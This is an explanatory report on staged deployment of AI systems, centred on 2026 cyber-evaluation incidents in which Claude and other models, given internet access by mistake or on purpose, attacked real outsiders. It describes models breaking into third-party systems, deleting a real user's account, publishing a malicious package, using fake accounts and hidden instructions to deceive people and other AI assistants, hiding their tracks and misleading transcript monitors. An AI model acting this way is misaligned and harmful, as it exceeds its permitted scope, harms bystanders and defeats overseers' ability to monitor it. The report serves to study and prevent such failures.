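# From Sandboxed Tests to Live Consequences: How AI Systems and Other Safety-Critical Technologies Are Moved Between Stages

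## From sealed test to live use: the stages and the terms

Staged deployment is the practice of introducing a new technology in steps, so that its early mistakes do little harm. Drug developers give a new compound to a few volunteers before giving it to patients, and software companies send an update to a small share of machines before the rest. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models similarly move from tests on isolated computers to public release. This process failed in several places in the summer of 2026, when AI models acted on the real systems of outside organizations during security exercises.

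The path starts in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated so that a program running inside it cannot affect anything outside. It ends in a live system, which people or organizations depend on and where actions have real effects. Several stages usually lie between the two.

### An email agent, stage by stage

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The developers of an agent that reads and answers email, for example, start in a sandbox, with an invented inbox of messages from fictional customers. If the agent deletes everything, they restore the inbox from a copy, and nobody outside the team is exposed. They learn whether the agent can do the job as they imagine it. They can also stage events that would be harmful in real use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with an agent that works inside a web browser.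 Its *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, describes 123 test cases in which an attacker hid instructions in material the agent would read. In one, an email posing as a notice from the employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking. Across all types of attack, 23.6% succeeded at first, and 11.2% succeeded after Anthropic added defenses.

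Next, the developers give the email agent real mail and let it draft replies that nobody sends. This is called shadow mode, which means running a system on real inputs and recording its decisions without letting them take effect. Hospitals call it a silent trial. The developers can compare each draft with the reply the person actually wrote, but they can't see what would have happened if the draft had been sent. Shadow mode still puts the account holders' privacy at risk, because a new program is reading their email and could leak it.

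The agent then starts sending emails for 1% of accounts. This is a canary release, in which a new version goes to a small share of machines or users first and is released more widely only if the measurements stay good. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers, calls the part of the service that gets the change the canary and the remainder the control, and describes the release as a comparison between the two. In its example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it receives, so releasing it to 5% of traffic limits failures to 1% of all traffic. A customer can now read a wrong price in one of the agent's emails and act on it. The developers can perform a rollback, which means returning to the previous version or stage after a problem. This may take minutes and restores the software, but it doesn't recall emails already sent. The people exposed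 are the account holders and everyone they write to, and few recipients will know that a program wrote the email.

The next stage is a limited release, in which the company offers the agent under conditions to selected customers who have agreed to take part, before offering it to everyone. Much of the new evidence comes from these customers, who connect the agent to shared inboxes and old filing rules that the developers never thought of, and complain when it goes wrong. The company can withdraw access, though again it cannot recall a letter the agent has sent. Anthropic invited 1,000 subscribers to try its browser agent, looked for people whose setups were not safety-critical, and blocked the agent from financial websites.

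Companies do not always follow this order or go through every stage. Before its pilot, Anthropic had its own staff use early versions to schedule meetings and draft email. This is internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Because the meetings and emails are real, it is live use, though it is easy to mistake for testing.

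General release makes the email agent available to everyone, including people who want to attack it. Customers stop checking its replies and arrange their work around it, so a rollback now disrupts them too. Most of the new evidence from this stage concerns failures too rare to turn up earlier.

A gate is the decision point between any two stages, including the evidence, the criteria and the person or body that decides. In Google's canary, the evidence is the error rates of the two groups, the criterion is the largest difference allowed between them, and software can make the decision, either rolling back automatically or calling an engineer. Other gates have looser criteria. Anthropic let in its 1,000 users while about one in nine attacks still succeeded in its tests. It wanted that rate much closer to zero before a wider release but gave no figure.

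### Why a sealed test is never enough

Testing an agent on a small or invented inbox can miss problems that appear in a real one, as Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, found in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, a step in which the software shortens the record of an agent's work so that the model can still take it in. The instruction to wait was lost, and the agent began deleting messages. Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, show that she repeatedly told the agent to stop, couldn't halt it from her phone, and ran to the computer. Goldman writes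 that the agent was deleting the entire inbox, but the commands legible in Yue's screenshot were aimed at older mail outside a list of messages to keep.

More runs on the test inbox would probably not have revealed this problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger the step that failed. Yue had in effect set up a shadow mode, but it depended entirely on an instruction in the agent's memory. If she had given the agent read-only access to the account, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing that instruction.

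Test scores can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, which inflates scores. Scores can also be too low, as when a capable agent gets stuck on a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website. Kapoor and colleagues propose running a few long tasks in the real world and reading the records closely. They had an agent write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000, of which $25 was for development. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review process, and because the test was not in a sandbox, the false number went to a real company.

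So making a test more realistic also makes it harder to contain. A network connection, for example, makes a test more like live use but also lets an agent's mistakes affect outside systems. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides a sandbox's limits into three kinds. Tooling limits restrict what the agent can use, host limits keep it from taking over the computer it runs on, and network limits control what it can reach beyond that computer. Tightening all three makes the test safe but leaves the agent able to do rather little. Evaluators also have trouble predicting which tools a capable agent will need, and AISI built its own toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran code safely but blocked access to the internet or the file system. Loosening the limits makes a test less safe and also weakens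 it scientifically. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody can repeat an open-world test exactly, since the internet changes, and that a single success is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a typical attempt.

A more realistic sandbox does not solve the separate problem of scale. Suppose the email agent gives away a password in one reply out of 100,000. If each reply goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 1% for a test of 1,000 replies and above 99.99% for a million live replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluators typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce an unwanted behavior, even if a single try shows nothing wrong. The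 highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. After a logarithmic transformation they fall roughly on a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

That helps whoever decides at a gate, but the method assumes that live queries resemble the test queries. Yue's real inbox did not resemble her test inbox. People also keep inventing new forms of attack, which Anthropic gave as one reason for its browser pilot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an evaluation gap. It cites one study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark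 scores stayed about the same. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

### How the boundary fails

A test can have real consequences while everyone believes it is sealed. For example, the developers of the email agent might invent the inbox but forget that the test machine uses the company's working mail server. If a made-up customer has a real person's address, the agent will email that person without attacking anything, simply by doing what it was asked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents that the company reported that July to a mistake of this kind, in which an outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that should not have been there. The result is an unannounced transition, a change from simulated to real consequences that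 the system, its operators or the people affected are not told about. A developer can also cause one knowingly, by letting the email agent write to strangers who don't know that they are part of a trial.

Sometimes a sandbox is open on purpose, and the problem lies in the scope, meaning the systems and actions that a test or task permits. Suppose the developers let the email agent search the web for facts to put in its replies, but don't tell it not to open accounts or write to people who never wrote first. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar gap. The institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not specifically told them to leave real people alone. AISI insists that this was not an escape. That is correct but only slightly reassuring, because the agents could reach real people without escaping.

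In an actual breach, the system gets through a barrier that was closed. The email agent, for example, might find a flaw in the mail program and use it to run commands on the computer running it. Anthropic uses the term "sandbox escape" only for such cases, where a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, and counts misconfigurations separately. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed sandbox.

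The distinction matters because each case needs a different fix. A check before every run helps when someone has connected a sandbox to the internet by accident; stronger isolation does not. When the scope is unstated, the limits need to be written down. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the sandbox turns out to be connected, the instruction still applies, but the description is false. The cases also provide different evidence about the model. A breach shows that it can defeat a defense, while using access that was left open does not, though what the model does with that access may be just as worrying.

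Harm can follow even when containment works, if the people at a gate pass a system they should have held back. Google warns that loose criteria let a bad release through, while overly strict ones raise so many false alarms that engineers may start to ignore the canary. The choice of measurement matters as much as the threshold. If the email company counts only replies that fail to send, it will treat a polite reply with the wrong price as a success. It would also learn little from a 1% trial on a quiet weekend about how the system performs on a busy Monday morning.

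### Why capability tests run without safeguards

AI companies use safety classifiers on many of their released models. These are separate programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and block prohibited ones. Evaluators who want to know how dangerous a model could be often switch them off. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* states that identifying dangerous capabilities requires examining a model at the upper limit of its abilities; drawing those abilities out is called elicitation. If a model fails to write an attack program while a classifier filters its output, evaluators can't tell from the score whether the model lacked the ability or the filter blocked the result. Evaluators also can't count on the filter to stop a determined user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have got around the best current safeguards, for instance by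 breaking a harmful task into smaller steps.

Testing a model with reduced safeguards removes a layer of protection. The first stage is ordinarily the safest, but here the model being tested has fewer restraints than the one on sale, and the sandbox becomes the main barrier between it and the outside world. Anthropic acknowledged after the July incidents that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Security tests put unusual strain on that layer because models do better on them by persisting and looking for ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even rare behavior can appear. AISI and Anthropic have both since moved toward containment. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in cyber tests, where it used to be standard, and Anthropic asks that such tests run without it by default. How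 well the new rules work is unknown. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists a tested protocol for evaluations with modified safeguards as an open research problem. The protocol would cover containment, oversight and the conditions for stopping.

### Four questions for every transition

The technologies in the following cases have little in common, but we can compare them by asking four questions about each case. Who allowed the next step? What information did the system and the people around it have about the change? What limited the damage? Who noticed when something went wrong?

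Yue herself allowed the move to her real inbox. Her message presented it as one more inbox to check and repeated the instruction to wait that had worked before. She noticed the problem because she was watching her phone, and only her run to the computer limited the damage.

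## Claude in 2026: told it was a simulation, connected to the internet

Yue knew that she was giving her agent a real inbox, but until late July 2026, nobody at Anthropic knew that some of its security tests were connected to the real internet. In seven runs of those tests, four Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems.

All seven runs were capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the player must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises for AI developers, supplied the test environments. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also did not list permitted targets or limit where the models could search. The safety classifiers were off, as is usual in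 capability tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents involving six of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) adds a fourth and gives a much less favorable account of how the models behaved.

### What the models did

Claude models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. It is the main evidence of how each model interpreted its surroundings, although it can omit things that influenced the model.

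The earliest incident, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer do the task, and tried to quit. The quit command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for the flag and took over a third party's machine. There it collected more passwords, loosened the security settings and read one person's private information. It described the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and raised the possibility of an unrelated owner in 1%. It never asked whether it had permission. The session ended when the model reached its text limit.

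An internal research model, which Anthropic does not plan to release, also lost its target. The test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model went looking for the machine, reached the public internet, and used about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) working out whether what it had found was real. It decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then scanned about 9,000 addresses, mistook some nearby machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a means of remote control. About 200 actions later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack. It was the only one of the four models to stop because its target was real.

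Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the seven runs, all against the same victim. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then came across a real company with almost the same name. The model noted in its reasoning that the website was real and that the 433 people in the database were real users. It still downloaded their email addresses, pulled chat histories and deleted a user's account, and it stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. It had assumed that a company with the right name that it could reach from the exercise network must be part of the exercise. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

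Claude Mythos 5 put the largest number of strangers at risk. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It dismissed that concern after concluding that the whole scene was staged, because it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. Registering with PyPI required an email address, and the model believed it needed a phone number to get one. It took hundreds of actions looking for a number, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for it, before finding a free email provider and publishing the package. Fifteen outside systems installed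 it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model took the systems that installed the package for scripted actors, and it was preparing another package when the session timed out.

The package did little damage, mainly because of who installed it and how quickly it was removed. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. PyPI removed the package in under an hour. *Edition 14* of a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026) cites public records showing that it was quarantined within 18 minutes of its publication on July 18, after 19 downloads with the standard installer. The genuine package with a similar name had about 778,000 downloads that day. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic defenses with the removal, while *KI außer Kontrolle* (Heute, 2026), an Austrian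 newspaper report, credits a Vienna security expert who spotted the malware and warned of it. The two accounts may be compatible. Neither describes Anthropic or Irregular doing anything to limit the harm, although each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### How Anthropic found the runs

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began investigating on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sandbox and into a real company's systems. By July 24, Anthropic had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On July 27, it notified Irregular and the three affected organizations. The two organizations it initially reached had noticed nothing, though the earliest of these intrusions dated from April.

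An AI agent had done much of this first search, and it missed a set of transcripts (records of the test sessions). Anthropic's staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The set included the January incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar severity.

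The totals don't show how often a connected model goes wrong. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 are runs in which a model *could* have got online. The rate may be far higher among runs where a connection was actually open and the model was stuck.

### Did the models believe it was a simulation?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic reasoned that it had told its models there was no internet and asked them to break into something, and that security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not necessarily real. The models had therefore acted on a false belief that they held "arguably reasonably". The company was also somewhat reassured that the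 internal research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped on its own. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos reached a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, concluding from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures that the main problem was containment.

This explanation relied on the models' statements about what they believed. Anthropic conceded in September that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and reported experiments that tested the statements.

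The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that it was connected to the real internet. They showed each tool result from the incident, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The researchers made a similar comparison for the internal research model, covering only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real. Separate copies judged 66% of those results to come from real systems, compared with 31% for the model during the run.

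Bias explains only part of this gap. The copies had not read the false assurance that there was no internet access, which would give a player who trusts the organizers good reason to think a realistic website was part of the simulation. The copies also had to answer a direct question that the model in the run could ignore.

The false assurance can't as easily explain why Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The assurance had been in the prompt from the start, and the evidence against it had been growing. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might have real effects. Just after it had committed itself to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the package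 went online. Compaction, the shortening of the record that undid Yue's instruction, may account for some of the change. The share fell further after the first compaction and rose back to about 40% after the second.

The answers also depended on who Mythos 5 was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, when challenged, called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less. A model that gives contradictory answers cannot be reporting its beliefs accurately in all of them. Follow-up questions are an imprecise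 test, though, because small changes in wording alter the replies.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with natural language autoencoders, which turn that activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the descriptions contained a signal that the surroundings were real. This would be consistent with the model having doubts that it didn't write down, but the autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own. Some descriptions presented the model's answers as a justification for continuing, which may just be an accurate summary of the text it was writing.

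### What made them stop

To find out what could have changed the outcome, the researchers used resampling: they reran a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often after editing what it saw. With Mythos 5, they first made the surroundings look more real, for example by adding details from genuine security certificates. When they reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without the added evidence. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns in both cases.

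When the researchers inserted one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model did not go on to publish the package by the original route in any rerun. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity had followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns had. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum is the cause, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents. These results suggest that a sentence at the top of the prompt won't reliably contain an agent during a long run like that of Mythos 5, which lasted almost 1,900 actions.

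For Opus 4.7, which already accepted that the company was real, permission mattered more. Asked at various points, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorization. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization, it answered every time that nobody had. In reruns of the original transcript, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old barely changed this rate, to about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading data, not altering it. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model seems to have had the right rule available but almost never applied it unprompted, since it raised the question of ownership or permission in only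 1.5% of reruns.

The researchers changed the internal research model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. In reruns from a later point, where it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The Opus 4.6 version tried and failed to quit eight times, which suggests that it might have used this option too. Without the option, the internal model kept searching, even when the researchers showed it only unmistakable evidence that a target was real. It left that target alone but always went looking for a simulated one, which could have led it to another real system.

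The reruns also weaken the most hopeful part of the July report. When restarted from the point where it had recognized a real company, the internal model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the decisions are closely linked, as Anthropic says they may be, it could go on indefinitely. Evidence that the company was real did affect the model's behavior, since it never backed off when the company's name was replaced with an invented one. When the researchers wrote into the model's own reasoning that the company was real, it stopped every time.

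Resampling has weaknesses. Each rerun starts from a transcript that already contains bad behavior, which the model may simply continue. Another Claude model also has to make up the outside world's replies, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions, such as 69% against 23%, more than any single rate.

### An operational failure or a failure of the models?

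Anthropic's September report attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both before. It found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals, coordinating with other agents or hiding what they did.

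The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. This is a strong argument, since the same supplier built all four tests and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened on an isolated network. But a network fault doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 deleted an account at a company it had described as real, or why Mythos 5 thought that hunting for cryptocurrency was part of a game. The open connection let the models harm outsiders, and the experiments help explain why they went on for hours.

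In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But its later simulations suggest that stating the scope would not have been enough for Mythos 5.

### Would newer models do the same?

In those simulations, an AI model acts as an auditor that simulates the outside world and tries to draw out bad behavior. One scenario is a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. A second scenario uses ordinary software work that a model can't finish without probing or breaking the sandbox. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were the newest models tested.

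| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to get out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models improve on Mythos 5, as the company stresses, but they did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the capture-the-flag task. That is more a recovery from one very bad model than steady progress. The sandbox results look better, with clearly lower rates among most of the newer models. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst across all the replications.

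A third scenario imitated parts of the OpenAI incident in simplified form. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task.

The researchers also replayed the original transcripts with the newer models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 always declined to take the next step and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. At the point where the internal model turned on its neighbors, Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time, but Opus 5, which had always declined in the other transcript, almost always went ahead.

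It is uncertain how well these results predict live behavior. In every harmful capture-the-flag run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake, and it was right. The auditor's messages may reveal that the scenario is simulated, and when a model correctly recognizes a simulation, its actions there harm no one. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The experiment cannot establish what the same models would do if they wrongly concluded that a real situation was fake, as Mythos 5 did in July.

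### How Mythos 5 came to be released in this form

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the problem and found no single cause. One possibility is that much of a model's training takes place in simulations, where "this is simulated" is usually the correct answer, so the model may fall back on that answer whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that they were simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway, and the card was in fact fictional. But the rate of such episodes fell during training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward the habit.

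Anthropic also chose between two versions of Mythos 5 at a gate. Developers trained the first partly on tasks they had made impossible on purpose, rewarding it only for accepting failure. For the second, they left out these tasks, partly because they suspected the tasks made the model lazy, and added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake and says it won't accept such a compromise with more powerful models.

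A later experiment partly supports that judgment. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of alignment tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. But Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all averaged about 4.5 or more, and they did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag scenario. Biased reasoning as Anthropic measures it therefore can't be the whole explanation.

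### Which safeguards would have caught the runs

Anthropic ran its safeguards over the transcripts of the three July incidents. The safety classifiers on its released models would have blocked all three. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, and one flag is enough to end a session. New monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox also caught the behavior reliably. A third system, which checks each action of Anthropic's coding agent, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have refused only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run closely resembled a normal exercise.

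The monitor that reads transcripts after the fact performed worst. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, the share rose to about 50%. By contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the internal model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it had done. The search of 481 million transcripts also relied on Claude to read them. It found the Mythos 5 run, but such a search might miss a model that explains away its behavior more smoothly.

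### The outside investigation

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents.

METR has published two other pieces of work on Anthropic since September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much more access for that study, but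 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Similar redactions in the incident investigation would leave readers with METR's conclusions and little means of checking them. Outsiders can at least examine one of the seven runs, because Anthropic has published the 1,022-page Mythos 5 transcript.

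## Tests given the real internet on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

In the four Claude incidents, the internet connection was a mistake. In July 2026 AISI deliberately gave models internet access in a security test, and Anthropic did the same in tests of how its models handle ordinary websites. In both cases, models acted on people who did not know a test was under way.

### AISI's test of July 25 to 28

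AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for an agent to attack, by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. As was usual in AISI's cyber tests at the time, the model developers' cyber classifiers were off and the agents could use the open internet, as a human attacker could.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in about one run in five, a kind of rate that can't be calculated from Anthropic's totals. The task was hard and in some runs faulty, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

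In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the intended victim is likely to use). It submitted a pull request (a proposed change) containing malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. It had researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and it created several fake accounts to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the pull request in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also wrote hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants, and sent messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service.

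The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public was also suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the same actions as having "impacted real people and organizations". The two statements are compatible only if "harm" excludes the time the maintainer spent fending off a group of invented critics.

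AISI found out because the agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, the unsanctioned behavior had started on July 25, and the alert came from a general monitor that wasn't designed to watch the agents. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, it might have continued for longer. Someone outside AISI had probably become suspicious first, since the agent had time to respond to the public challenge before AISI stopped it.

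The open connection also let separate runs affect each other. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Besides being dangerous, this makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent that uses another's accounts is not making an independent attempt.

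### AISI's explanation

AISI lists several causes. The most important for staged deployment is that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Permission granted to weaker agents therefore carried over to stronger ones without a new gate. The agents AISI had told to attack something had the most freedom online, because it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

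In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward rule-breaking, which fits what happened when two of Anthropic's models lost their targets. This can't be the full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

The agents also had no instruction to leave real people alone or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). AISI says it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI also had no live monitor that could have blocked an action before it took effect.

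AISI discovered something important and published its account within a week. It describes the test as a "controlled evaluation" and the discovery as the kind it exists to make, but the controls protected AISI's own systems. Outside those systems, the main protection was a maintainer who read the code carefully.

### What the later experiments found

On October 23, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model behaved as it did. The researchers rebuilt the incident as a simulation without internet access. They took the summary of the model's work when it was about to submit the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer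 and the scope.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true attack rate could be from about 3% to 31%. An explicit prohibition in July would therefore probably have prevented most, but not all, such attacks. However, the researchers put the prohibition in the summary, while an evaluator would normally put it in the prompt.

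The reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as fictional were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. A human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that during the original test, the model had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because keywords and internet address lookups happened to match. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness would presumably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

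Six of the seven models in this experiment, not just Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. Two of the six were OpenAI's. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three, all of them Claude models. Without being asked, the models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model.

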